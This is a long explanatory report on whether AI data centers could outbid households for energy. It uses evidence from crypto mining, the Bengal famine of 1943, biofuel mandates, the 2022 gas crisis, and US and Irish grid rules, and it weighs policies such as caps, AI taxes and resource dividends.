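In upstate New York, cryptocurrency mining cost the average household an extra $88 a year, or about $7 a month, which is 7% of a typical New York bill. The average small business paid an extra $168 a year. In total, mining cost households $204 million a year and small businesses $92 million. Local governments collected almost $40 million in extra taxes, about 14% of the combined cost. Electricity producers gained at least $62 million, but that money went to their owners.

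These estimates may be too high. Bitcoin has the same price everywhere, so the method attributes to mining anything else that raised electricity prices when Bitcoin was expensive. In January 2018, for example, Bitcoin was near its peak during an unusually cold winter. Benetton and colleagues adjust for temperature, and the results are similar when they look only at month-to-month changes, but a jump in the price of natural gas could still bias the estimates. Taken literally, their estimate also implies that Bitcoin's rise from about $600 in 2016 to $7,500 in 2018 increased wholesale prices by about 42%, which is a large effect for an industry they could find in only 15 communities.

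### Plattsburgh's moratorium

The evidence is more direct in Plattsburgh, a city of about 20,000 people near the Canadian border. Two mining companies accounted for about 10% of local electricity demand in January and February 2018. The city did not have enough cheap power to meet both the miners' demand and the extra demand from cold weather, so it bought more at higher prices and spread the cost across all its customers. Average household bills rose by about $10 in January, according to Utility Dive.

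The authorities responded within weeks. In March 2018 Plattsburgh's city council unanimously banned new mining operations for 18 months, and electricity use soon returned to a pattern like a neighboring town's. That month state regulators also let Plattsburgh and dozens of other municipal utilities charge miners higher rates. Miners used up to a third of some utilities' power, and the regulators wanted to keep existing customers' prices from soaring, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin miners can now be charged extra for electricity* (2018). The new rates applied to customers that drew more than 300 kilowatts and used more than 250 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, compared with perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatt-hours per square foot for a house.

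New York went further in 2022 and stopped approving new mining operations that take power directly from fossil fuel plants. Other states considered laws to protect miners from such restrictions, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Debate Whether to Restrict — Or Invite — Crypto Mining* (2023).

### Shortages where governments fix the price

In China, provincial governments set electricity prices and rarely change them, so cryptocurrency miners couldn't bid prices up. When miners used more power than the grid could spare, other customers faced rationing. Benetton and colleagues compared 52 inland Chinese cities that had mines with others that did not. They estimated that after miners arrived, wages were 10% lower than they would otherwise have been, and investment in buildings and equipment was 19% lower. These effects are surprisingly large for one industry, and miners may have chosen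 cities that were already heading for trouble. But it is plausible that rationing reduced wages and investment, because factories that can't get enough power have to cut production even when the official price is low.

China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and many miners moved abroad. America's share of the world's mining rose from about 8% in 2020 to more than 30% after the ban. Others went to Kazakhstan, where the grid operator cut off licensed miners in January 2022 during a winter power shortage. In May 2021, Iran banned mining for about four months after blackouts in its big cities. Drought had also reduced hydropower, so miners were not the only cause of the blackouts. The government said most miners had no license, which made the ban hard to enforce.

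### The most a miner can pay

A miner who already owns a machine will run it only while the coins are worth more than the electricity. Ignoring repairs and other small costs,

break-even electricity price = value of coins mined ÷ kilowatt-hours used

A Bitcoin-mining machine that draws 3.5 kilowatts uses 84 kilowatt-hours a day. If it earns $8.40 a day, it breaks even when power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If wholesale power costs 4 cents, miners with such machines can bid the price up to 10 cents, but above that they would save money by switching off. If Bitcoin's price halves, their limit falls to 5 cents. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Cryptocurrency Developments* describes miners shutting down equipment when electricity and maintenance cost more than they earn.

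Greenidge, a company in upstate New York, can use the electricity from its own power plant to mine bitcoin or sell it to the grid. Its chief financial officer said that "we do whichever is more profitable at any given time." When the grid is short of power and the price is high, the plant can therefore go back to supplying homes.

Miners as a group also face a limit on what they can pay for power. Bitcoin issues about 450 new coins a day however many machines compete, so each new machine reduces what the others earn and what their owners can bid. At an assumed price of $100,000 a coin, the new coins would be worth $45 million a day, and transaction fees would add a little more. If miners spent the full $45 million on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, they could buy about 164 terawatt-hours a year, a third of what the world's data centers used in 2025.

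AI buyers can pay far more for power than miners can. A B200 chip brings in $4.76 per kilowatt-hour, nearly 50 times the example miner's limit. A price that would shut down every miner in a region would barely affect an AI data center. Miners also divide a fixed daily reward, while AI revenue can grow as new uses bring in new customers, although more computing would still push rents down.

Governments may also find AI buyers harder to cut off than cryptocurrency miners. Mining brings a town few jobs, and its owners can move the profits anywhere. A city commissioner in Missoula, Montana, complained that one mine used a third as much electricity as all the county's homes and employed 19 people. AI data centers also need few workers once they are running, but many states subsidize them, and businesses and public services increasingly depend on them. Plattsburgh could turn miners away without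 disrupting anyone else's work, while switching off a large AI data center could interrupt services at distant hospitals and banks.

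## When have richer buyers taken food or fuel from poorer ones?

Famines and fuel shortages, unlike the memory market, test the argument on necessities. Several of them involved richer buyers. Economists have argued most about the Bengal famine of 1943, in British India. It killed two to three million people, according to the economist S. R. Osmani.

### How people can starve when there is food

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) explains famine by looking at how people get food, whereas most explanations begin with a shortage of it. He defines a person's "entitlement" as all the combinations of goods they could legally obtain with what they own and what they can earn or trade. People starve when none of those combinations includes enough food.

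A landless laborer owns little besides her ability to work, so for her

food she can buy = days of work × daily wage ÷ price of food

A labourer who buys her food with her wages can buy half as much if she finds work on half as many days, if her wage halves, or if the price of food doubles. All three can happen without the country having less food. A peasant who eats his own rice is safe from all three, though he can still lose his land or his crop.

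In his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen stressed that "entitlement" describes what the law lets people have, not what they deserve. He had written earlier that "famine deaths can reflect legality with a vengeance". His theory doesn't cover looting, much as the argument about AI buyers doesn't cover seizure.

Sen also distinguishes boom famines from slump famines. In a boom famine, some people's incomes grow, and their spending raises the price of food for everyone else. In a slump famine, the victims' incomes collapse, and prices may hardly rise because the hungry have no money to bid with. During the 1973 famine in Ethiopia's Wollo province, food in the provincial capital cost about as much as it did outside the famine area, and some food left Wollo for places where people could pay. Anyone who watched only prices could have missed that famine. AI could cause either kind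 of hardship, or both at once if it raised energy prices while lowering wages.

### A boom in Bengal

The Bengal famine of 1943 happened during an economic boom. After Japan captured Rangoon, the Burmese capital, in March 1942, the government paid for unprecedented military construction in Bengal, largely by printing money. In Calcutta, a maund of rice (about 82 pounds) cost 13 to 14 rupees in December 1942, 21 rupees in March 1943 and 37 in August.

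Sen compared farm wages with food prices across the province, setting both at 100 for 1939–40.

| Year | Farm wage | Food price | Food a wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1940–41 | 110 | 109 | 101 |
| 1941–42 | 115 | 160 | 72 |
| 1942–43 | 125 | 385 | 32 |
| First half of 1943–44 | 130 | 385 | 34 |

The wages and prices in the table cover slightly different months, but local records from the Birbhum district show an even steeper fall in what wages could buy. In May 1943 a day's wage there bought 24% as much rice as it had in December 1941. Laborers also earned much of their yearly income around the December harvest, before the worst of the price rise.

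People who sold other things suffered too, because hungry customers stop paying for luxuries. By the summer of 1943 a barber in Birbhum had to give more than five haircuts to buy the rice that one haircut had bought in December 1941. Fishermen also lost boats, because the authorities had removed all those that could carry more than ten passengers so that Japanese invaders couldn't take them.

Soldiers, workers on military projects and most residents of Calcutta were among those who could pay more. Employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million of the city's workers and their dependents to keep war production going. From March 1943 the government bought rice for the city at market prices in the countryside, where prices then rose sharply. Rural laborers were competing with the government as well as better-paid workers.

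A survey of 386 villages found that 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm laborers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944. Among peasants and sharecroppers, who grew their own rice, the figure was 1.3%.

Relief came late. A code from 1883 required officials to organize work and rations once they declared a famine, but they never declared one. The governor explained that "we simply have not the food to give the prescribed ration".

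### Was there enough rice?

By Sen's count, the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. With wheat included, the supply per person was still about 9% higher than in 1941. He concluded that war spending started the price rise, and that panic and speculation then kept rice off the market and turned a moderately poor harvest into a disaster.

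The historian Mark Tauger disputed this in a 2011 exchange of letters with Sen in *The New York Review of Books*. He argued that Sen's figures came mainly from crop forecasts, not final harvests, and missed a severe fungal disease that had spread through the rice in late 1942. Sen replied that he had used the official inquiry's corrected figures and that the inquiry had known about the disease. He added that the plant scientists Tauger relied on had measured crops at only two research stations, in a province of 27 districts. But Tauger's doubt seems reasonable, because the corrections mostly changed the estimated area of rice, while a fungus reduces the yield per acre.

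Weather records do not settle the matter. *Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (2019) examined six major famines and found that all except the 1943 famine were linked to dry soil. That rules out drought in 1943, but not crop losses from the cyclone that had hit or from fungus, which thrives in wet weather.

Sen's explanation also has trouble accounting for all the food. If supply was close to normal and millions ate far less than usual, somebody must have eaten or stored the rest. Bowbrick, an economist and longtime critic of Sen, calculates that the favored groups would have had to eat more than three times their normal amount, but he says wartime records show that people in Calcutta ate less than usual.

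The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, found little sign of large hoards, though officials at the time blamed hoarding for the missing rice. In August 1943, 2,850 officers searched about 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighboring Howrah and found roughly a month's food. Of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 involved rice.

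Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortfall, which Bengal might have survived in peacetime. The province had little to spare, since even a normal crop provided less than 2,000 kilocalories a day for each adult man or the equivalent. A leading merchant estimated the 1943 shortfall at a million tons, about a ninth of a normal year's output. An official plan called for the rest of India to send 370,000 tons of rice over a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. Britain's war cabinet refused to divert enough ships to make up the difference. As late as January 1943, the viceroy told Bengal's premier to find rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short".

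Ó Gráda's account explains the failed searches better than hidden hoards do. But a shortfall alone can't explain who starved. If everyone had shared the loss of a ninth of the rice, they would all have eaten somewhat less, which would still have been dangerous in such a poor province. Instead, higher prices shifted most of the loss onto people whose wages bought a third of what they used to.

The dispute matters less for energy than for Bengal, because it would be clear where the electricity had gone: AI buyers would use what they bought.

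### Cash crops and famine in nineteenth-century India

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith gives two examples in which, he argues, markets sent local resources to rich people far away. Farms use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Cash crops, which farmers grow to sell instead of eat, are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

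The Colorado River is a doubtful example. Many farms there hold their water through old legal rights and pay much less for it than cities do, so they have not outbid anyone.

India is a better example. Suppose a farmer's field there could grow grain for five people, or cotton that sold for enough to buy grain for eight. In a normal year, cotton is the better choice. If drought then tripled the price of grain, the same cotton would buy food for fewer than three people, even if the crop survived. By paying more for cotton, a distant mill owner would have outbid grain buyers for the use of the field months before anyone was hungry, without taking any grain the farmer already had.

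Historians disagree about how much such choices mattered compared with the weather. *Famines in India* argues that famines in India's dry regions came mainly from a lack of water and only secondarily from a lack of food. In its account, they ended around 1900 as more people gained access to water. Drought also accompanied five of the six famines in the soil study.

But the same study found five major droughts without a famine, three of them after India became independent in 1947. Mongabay-India's *Most famines in South India under British rule due to minor rainfall* (2021) describes research linking most of those famines to small changes in rainfall, not extreme ones. It also cites a finding that the southern drought of 2016 to 2018 was worse than the one behind the Great Madras Famine of the 1870s. The recent drought led to a water crisis in Chennai but not mass starvation.

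Drought evidently did much more harm in some circumstances than in others, but none of this evidence isolates the effect of cash crops. Isolating it would require comparing districts that grew a lot of cotton with districts that grew little during the same drought. Smith's example is plausible, but it only weakly supports his argument.

### When cars competed for corn

Biofuels are a closer parallel to AI because machines, rather than richer people, used the food. American distillers make ethanol, an alcohol, from corn, and filling a 25-gallon tank with it takes about nine bushels. That corn has enough calories to feed a person for more than a year, although about a third of it ends up as animal feed.

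A 2005 American law required fuel companies to use 7.5 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year by 2012, most of it ethanol, and a later standard raised the requirement. In 2007 and 2008 grain prices rose steeply around the world, and people in dozens of countries protested. Until then, the inflation-adjusted cost of 2,000 calories a day from a staple crop had generally been falling since 1915, according to *Agricultural Commodities and the U.S. Ethanol Mandate* (2010), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

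To work out how much of the increase came from ethanol, economists need to know how strongly farmers and eaters respond to prices. Roberts and Schlenker (2010), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, used past harvests to find out. A bad harvest runs down the world's grain stores and raises the price that farmers expect for the next crop. How much more they then plant gives an estimate of the supply elasticity. For a modest change,

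price increase ≈ share of supply diverted ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where the demand elasticity is the percentage by which people cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Roberts and Schlenker predicted that the mandate would raise world food prices by about 30%. It increased world demand for these crops by a little over 5%, according to Roberts and Tran (2012), so the two elasticities must add up to about 0.17. If a third of the diverted calories return as feed, the net diversion is about 3.3% and the price increase about 20%. Roberts and Schlenker gave the same 20% when they published the final version in 2013.

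In the 30% case, they estimated that food buyers would lose the equivalent of $155 billion a year. The loss would have been larger if farmers had not responded by planting more land.

Other estimates are lower. Roberts and Tran attribute 11% to 30% of the rise in food prices from 2005 to 2011 to the mandate. These are shares of the increase, so they imply a smaller effect than a 30% rise in the price itself. Hausman, Auffhammer and Berck calculated that shifting cropland to ethanol raised the 2007 price of corn by 24 cents a bushel, or less than 10%. Ethanol also doesn't explain the price of rice well. Hardly anyone turns rice into fuel, but its price rose faster than corn's in early 2008, after India and Vietnam restricted exports.

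A 20% increase in grain prices would annoy an American family, since grain is a small part of the price of a loaf of bread. A family that spends half its income on grain would need 10% more income to keep eating the same amount. Pueyo mentions the role of biofuels in recent famines when he warns that growth might put essential goods out of reach. Even the high estimates are far below the rise in food prices that laborers faced in Bengal.

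The mandate also makes this an imperfect test of what markets do by themselves. It requires fuel companies to keep buying ethanol even when they would otherwise stop because it costs too much compared with gasoline. The case is therefore better evidence of how a large buyer can affect food prices when it barely responds to them, as AI buyers barely respond to the price of electricity. The mandate also reverses the fifth condition, because it reserved grain for cars instead of people.

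### Gas that went to Europe

In 2022 Russia cut off most of the gas it sent to Europe by pipeline. European companies replaced much of it with shipments of liquefied natural gas (LNG). Plants that liquefy gas take years to build, so Europe could get more only by outbidding other importers. Europe's benchmark gas price passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, compared with around €20 in a typical year of the previous decade.

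Pakistan and Bangladesh, which burn imported gas in their power plants, could not match those prices. In July 2022 Pakistan asked for offers on ten shipments and received none. That month Bangladesh stopped buying single shipments on the open market and began scheduled power cuts. Some areas of Pakistan lost power for 12 hours a day or more.

Long-term contracts did not fully protect Pakistan. Two suppliers, the Italian energy company Eni and the trading firm Gunvor, failed to deliver shipments they had promised. A seller can profit from breaking a contract if prices rise enough. Suppose it has agreed to sell gas at $12 per million British thermal units (the usual unit for LNG), with a penalty of 30% of that price for failing to deliver. If it sells to another buyer for $30 instead, it gains $18, pays a $3.60 penalty and is $14.40 better off per unit. Eni denied profiting from the missed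 deliveries and said its own supplier had let it down.

The power cuts had other causes besides Europe's bids. Pakistan was running out of foreign currency, and both countries had come to depend on imports as their own gas fields declined. But gas prices would have strained them much less if Europe had needed fewer shipments.

European governments also spent hundreds of billions of euros helping their citizens and businesses pay energy bills. This protected many people from hardship, but it let them keep using gas that buyers elsewhere wanted. Calcutta's food schemes had a similar effect on rural Bengal.

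The war that closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 repeated this pattern only in part. Qatar, which had been Pakistan's main supplier, ships its LNG through the strait. Pakistan therefore lost that gas because the route was closed, not because richer buyers outbid it. They could outbid it only afterward, when importers that had lost Qatari gas looked for shipments from elsewhere. Pakistanis had also installed many solar panels since 2022, so the country depended less on imported gas.

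### Relief, newspapers and elections

In Bengal, in the biofuel years and in 2022, supply responded slowly and poor people's incomes did not rise with prices. How much they suffered depended largely on whether anyone helped them in time.

Public relief can work even when no more food is available. In the earlier example, households with $100 got only 10 of 100 units because richer buyers spent $900. Suppose the units are sacks of rice and the government gives the households another $200. They then have $300 of the $1,200 total and get 25 sacks. The price rises from $10 to $12, so the richer buyers' $900 buys 75 sacks instead of 90. Sen accepts that such cash relief causes inflation, but when supply is fixed, the higher price is what moves food to the hungry. More food would help further, and he rejects the idea that governments have no reason to import food when high demand causes a famine.

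Sen's best-known claim is that democracies are unlikely to have famines. Voters can remove a government that lets people starve, and a free press makes hunger hard to ignore. In *Hunger and Entitlements*, he describes news reports as an early warning system that can also force officials to act. Ó Gráda cites supporting research by Besley and Burgess, who found that Indian state governments gave more disaster relief where more people read newspapers and where politicians had more to fear from elections.

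Bengal complicates the claim, because it had elected ministers and many newspapers in 1943. But wartime censors restricted reporting, and ministers expected the press to calm the public. *The Statesman*, the leading English-language daily in Calcutta, repeated the government's account for months before it published photographs of the starving in August. Ó Gráda suggests that war can weaken the protection that democracy usually gives. Famines also stopped in India's dry regions around 1900, decades before independence, so democracy can't be the whole explanation.

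Elections protect people mainly from neglect by their own governments. Bengal's voters could not remove the war cabinet in London that controlled the ships, and Pakistani families could not vote in the countries that outbid Pakistan for gas.

Sen also limits the claim to famine. He writes that a free press and a strong opposition may prevent mass starvation without ending persistent hunger, which kills more slowly and makes less dramatic news. If AI buyers gradually made energy unaffordable for the poorest households, the result might at first look more like persistent hunger than like the Bengal famine of 1943.

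## What rules keep energy for people, and would they last?

The fifth condition, that no rule reserves enough for people, already fails in part for electricity. An American family doesn't have to match a data center's offer, because its utility must supply it at a price that regulators have approved, whereas a laborer in Bengal who couldn't pay the market price of rice went without. How far these rules protect people depends on what they cover, who pays for them and whether governments keep them.

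### Why households don't bid for electricity

Most American utilities have a legal duty to serve. In return for a monopoly on the wires in its territory, a utility must supply every customer there who pays the approved rate, and it can't drop a family because someone else offers more. Regulators base the rate for each class of customers, such as homes or factories, on the cost of serving it, so the $4.76 per kilowatt-hour that a B200 chip earns doesn't become the household price. The household rate rises only when the utility's costs rise and regulators let it pass the increase on to customers.

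That still leaves families exposed to rising costs, which is how PJM's high capacity prices reached their bills. The duty also ends when a customer stops paying, so utilities could disconnect millions of households in 2024 without breaking it. Many states forbid disconnections in very cold weather, but the unpaid bill keeps growing.

The principle of serving every customer also benefits data centers, because it makes them hard to turn away even when they cause a shortage. In November 2025 PJM's market monitor filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power and long-distance lines. The monitor wanted PJM to be able to make large customers wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. FERC denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider.

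### Minimum payments and exit fees

States have more freedom to set the terms on which data centers connect. Many now use large-load tariffs, which are special prices and contract terms for very big customers. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that these tariffs are spreading and that states are taking a more active role.

Ohio adopted one of the best-known of these rules in July 2025. A new data center of more than 25 MW in AEP Ohio's territory must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it orders, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. It must also show that it can afford this, and it must pay a fee if it cancels. Developers had asked the utility for about 30 GW, and their requests fell to about 13 GW after the rule took effect.

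Such a tariff could have prevented most of the rate increase in the earlier example of a hypothetical utility. The utility built lines costing $240 million a year for a data center that then closed, and its other customers' rate rose from 12 cents to 14.4 cents. If the contract had required the data center to keep paying 85% of the cost of those lines, the other customers would have had to cover only $36 million a year, and their rate would have been about 12.4 cents.

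But the protection ends when the contract does, and power lines last for decades. A tariff also does little about the capacity price that Ohio shares with the rest of PJM.

Indiana is trying to separate the power plants as well. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, in November 2026 FERC approved contracts between the utility NIPSCO and a sister company formed to supply its large customers, an arrangement meant to protect the utility's other customers. Both companies still have to buy turbines from the same overbooked factories.

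### Who loses power first

When a grid runs short of power, its operator orders utilities to cut demand, and the utilities usually black out whole neighborhoods. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, more than four million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days.

In 2025, Texas changed who loses power first in a shortage with a law known as SB 6. It covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility cut them off while the grid operator is ordering blackouts. The operator can also tell large customers to switch to their backup generators when an emergency is imminent. Developers have to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere, which discourages speculative requests.

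This kind of curtailment rule reserves energy for people when they most need it, and data centers lose only a few hours of work a year. But it doesn't add supply. If 5 GW of data centers join a grid that was already 20 GW short in a storm, switching them off still leaves the grid 20 GW short.

PJM tried to go further in the summer of 2026. Under PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), new sites of 50 MW or more could connect without bringing their own new power supply, but utilities would have to cut them before other customers. The most that PJM could ask them to give up was

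maximum cut = the smaller of (capacity shortage) and (new large demand − new supply brought for it)

Suppose PJM is 6,831 MW short, as in its latest auction, and new data centers need 10,000 MW but have brought only 4,000 MW of new supply. PJM could cut the 6,000 MW they haven't covered, and the remaining 831 MW would have to come from elsewhere. If the data centers had brought no new supply, PJM could cut the full 6,831 MW, which it would divide among its zones. Utilities would have ten minutes to carry out each cut, and a data center could keep running on its own generators.

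Other customers would have paid the data centers for switching off. PJM reasoned that data centers that switch off first provide a service to everyone else, though one could as easily argue that they are only undoing a problem they caused. To protect households from higher prices, PJM also planned to exclude new data centers that lack their own supply from its capacity auctions, starting with the year that begins in June 2029. In the small grid described earlier, excluding the new data center would have kept the price at $50 per megawatt-day instead of $270.

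FERC rejected nearly all of this on October 9, 2026, accepting only PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such loads. The plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). PJM (2026) had argued in its filing that treating new data centers differently from other customers was fair because they cause the shortage. The decision left it largely to the states to decide whether to cut power to data centers first, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

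But FERC has approved one form of the idea. A service in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, lets large customers connect early if they accept interruptions until enough supply is in place.

### Federal rules in late 2026

PJM had also planned an emergency purchase of extra capacity, with offers due between September 30 and October 21. FERC suspended the plan for five months on September 29, questioning how PJM would divide the cost and what security it would demand from buyers. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess," according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026).

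PJM then revised the plan, which originally targeted 6,800 MW. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could now be as small as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large new customers, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If the new forecasts are right, power shortages are less likely, but households may pay a near-record capacity price until mid-2029 partly because utilities overestimated demand. The lower forecasts also support Lovins's complaint that utilities count data centers that developers never build.

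The federal government has also been rewriting the rules for connecting large customers across the country. In October 2025, the Department of Energy proposed that FERC take charge of these connections and make each new customer pay the full cost of the grid upgrades it requires. On June 18, 2026, FERC responded by ordering all six of the regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules or change them. In its order to PJM, FERC cited "a host of urgent challenges" in serving large customers while keeping power reliable and affordable (FERC, 2026). FERC did less than the Trump administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash," according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).

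The orders require a minimum payment toward the grid's costs, backed by collateral, so that other customers don't pay for a data center that never opens. According to the law firm White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, FERC also found it unfair for large customers to avoid transmission charges by subtracting the power they generate on site from the power they use. States still decide how much of the remaining cost falls on households. Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order still doesn't settle who pays for grid upgrades. The minimum payment doesn't determine how to divide the cost of a power line that everyone uses.

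The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study new power plants and new large customers together in a year-long review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). FERC had said in June that studying a large customer should take no more than 60 to 90 days. A joint review would make it easier to match new demand with new supply, which matters more to households than speed.

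### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The White House chose a voluntary approach. Under its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, announced on March 4, 2026, technology companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need and pay its full cost. The White House expanded the pledge in July to governors, utilities and more data center companies. By August 12 the pledge listed 282 companies and cooperatives and 23 governors, according to PJM. The companies include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

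President Trump promised that bills would "actually come down" because data centers would have electricity left over to sell to the grid. But Boak and Daly's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026) reports that the White House's data center pledge is nonbinding and that it's unclear whether consumers will see real savings. Critics quoted in Guillén, Wittenberg and Acharya's *Amid rising energy costs, Trump pushes data centers to pay more* (2026) called the pledge toothless. Patel's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (2026) reports that in the same week Congress was working on a law to keep data centers from shifting their costs onto other customers.

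It would be hard to find an effect on bills yet. Most of the price studies described earlier use data from before the pledge. PJM has already set its capacity prices through May 2029, and a gas turbine ordered on the day of the announcement might not arrive until 2032.

The pledge of "new" generation helps households only if the signers add plants that no one else would have built. Suppose a data center company pays for a gas plant that a utility would otherwise have built for its suburbs. The company has kept its promise, but the suburbs have to wait for another turbine. PJM's rejected plan tried to enforce that condition by refusing to count old plants that stay open past their closing dates, including those running under federal emergency orders. The plan's registry survived and may at least help outsiders see which companies have added any new supply.

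### Moratoria, elections and Ireland's limit

Some communities have refused data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year in August 2025, and Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project the same month. In early 2026, lawmakers in New York, Georgia and several other states proposed statewide pauses. A moratorium protects a town's water, land and local power lines, but a developer can move to the next county and buy power from the same regional grid. In PJM, a local moratorium therefore might not lower the town's bills.

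Voters can also replace the regulators. In November 2025, Georgians elected two Democrats to the state's utility commission after a campaign about power bills and data centers. Each defeated a sitting Republican with more than 60% of the vote. Before the winners took office, the commission approved nearly 10 GW of new supply for Georgia Power, mostly to serve data centers. Households could be paying for those plants long after the commissioners who approved them leave office.

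Ireland has restricted new data centers' access to its grid. Data centers used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and in 2023 their use overtook that of all urban homes combined. The grid operator largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in 2021. Some developers then asked for connections to the gas network so that they could generate their own power, which would have moved the competition from electricity to heating fuel. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the near-halt with conditions. A new data center must have enough generation or storage on or near its site to match its demand, and must make that capacity available to the wider market. Over time, it must also match most of its yearly use with new renewable power from Ireland.

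### Stronger rules for more capable AI

These rules deal with an industry that uses a twentieth of America's electricity. If AI became valuable enough to use almost any amount of energy, a minimum payment would hardly slow it down. Noah Smith has suggested three stronger measures: limiting the energy that goes to data centers, taxing AI's owners, and putting natural resources under public ownership with a dividend for everyone.

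We can compare these rules using the made-up town from the beginning of the report. It has 100 units of energy, and its households have $1,000 a day and need 50 units. An AI buyer will take any amount at $25 a unit or, in a more extreme case, at $100.

| Rule | Households' energy if AI offers $25 | If AI offers $100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 units | 10 units |
| AI may use at most 50 units | 50 | 50 |
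| AI buyer pays a fifth of its energy spending in tax, and the government spends the money elsewhere | 50 | 12.5 |
| Same tax, with the money paid to households | 60 | 30 |
| Households own a fifth of the energy and receive the revenue from it | 60 | 30 |

The last two rows match because both follow the same rule:

households' energy = (household budget ÷ AI's offer) + (public share × total supply)

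Here the public share is either the tax rate or the fraction of the energy that households own. As AI's offer rises, the first term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the public share. Households would need a public share of one half to be sure of 50 units at any price.

Smith called **a cap on energy for data centers** "the one simple super-regulation" in his exchange with Newman. A cap removes the fifth condition directly, and it applies however much AI buyers can pay. It would also support wages, as he and Newman agreed. When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he described it as a case for some limit, though perhaps not the hard cap Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

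The drawback of the cap is that some AI work doesn't get done. In the $25 case, the cap moves 10 units that the AI buyer valued at $250 to households that would have paid about $223 for them (1,000 × ln(50 ÷ 40)). Measured by willingness to pay, the town loses $27 a day. In the $100 case, it loses about $2,390 a day, and some of the lost AI work might have been medical research.

A cap also reserves energy for people as a group, not for each person, so rich households could still outbid poor ones for the 50 units. Preventing that requires guaranteeing each home a minimum amount, such as the 50 kilowatt-hours a month that South Africa gives poor households for free.

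AI companies could get around a cap on grid electricity by burning gas on site, so the cap would have to cover fuel as well. They could also build abroad, as cryptocurrency miners did when China banned them. Data centers in another country could then bid for the same shipments of natural gas, and the price of heating would rise at home anyway. More efficient chips would be a legal way around the limit. If computing per unit of energy kept doubling every 2.34 years, as in one of the earlier scenarios, a fixed cap would allow about 19 times as much AI after a decade. People would keep their energy, but the cap would protect their wages less and less.

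**Taxes on AI owners.** A tax on the energy AI uses weakens the first condition, because the AI buyer has less left to offer the seller. Giving the revenue to households also weakens the fourth. Part of the burden falls on energy companies. In the town, they would receive $20 a unit instead of $25, which would give them less reason to build new plants, so a badly designed tax could prolong the shortage.

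A tax on AI profits wouldn't change the price of energy, so it would help people only by funding the payments to households. It's also easier to avoid than a tax on electricity, because a company can record its profits in a country with low taxes but has to use electricity where its computers are. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, but they later exempted American companies from its main provisions. This suggests that governments can cooperate to limit tax avoidance, but that their cooperation can weaken.

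**Public ownership with a dividend.** Smith thought that nationalizing natural resources would be easier than taking over AI itself and would have the same result in the long run. Sharing the proceeds removes the fourth condition, because people's incomes then rise with the price of what they need. If the public owned all the energy and paid out all the revenue equally, then

dividend ÷ price = total supply ÷ population

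The price cancels out, so everyone could always afford an equal share. In practice, dividends would be smaller because some revenue has to pay for drilling, power plants and wires. But they would still grow whenever prices rose above those costs, which is when people would need them.

Alaska's version is much more modest. The state has put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2025 each eligible resident received $1,000, so a family of four got $4,000, about twice the yearly electricity bill of the household in the earlier example. But the fund holds investments from around the world, and its dividend doesn't follow the price of energy.

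A government would need an enormous amount of money to buy out the owners of oil, gas and land, and taking their property without paying would frighten investors. AI companies could buy energy from countries without such a fund. A dividend also wouldn't help people in places with few resources, unless richer countries shared theirs.

### Would a state that lived on AI protect people?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that protections like these would last. Governments now get most of their revenue from their citizens' work, so they have a reason to keep people productive and reasonably content. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Societies that neglected people's needs badly enough have tended to collapse because they couldn't function without human workers, but AI might remove this limit. AI companies could also use their growing wealth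 to influence policy, and governments could use AI to influence what their citizens think, which would make it harder for people to resist.

This argument is a problem for anyone who favors taxing AI, because the higher the tax and the more generous the payments, the more the state depends on revenue from the industry it is supposed to restrain. A cap reduces this danger by keeping AI a smaller part of the economy, but a government that needed money would be tempted to raise the cap.

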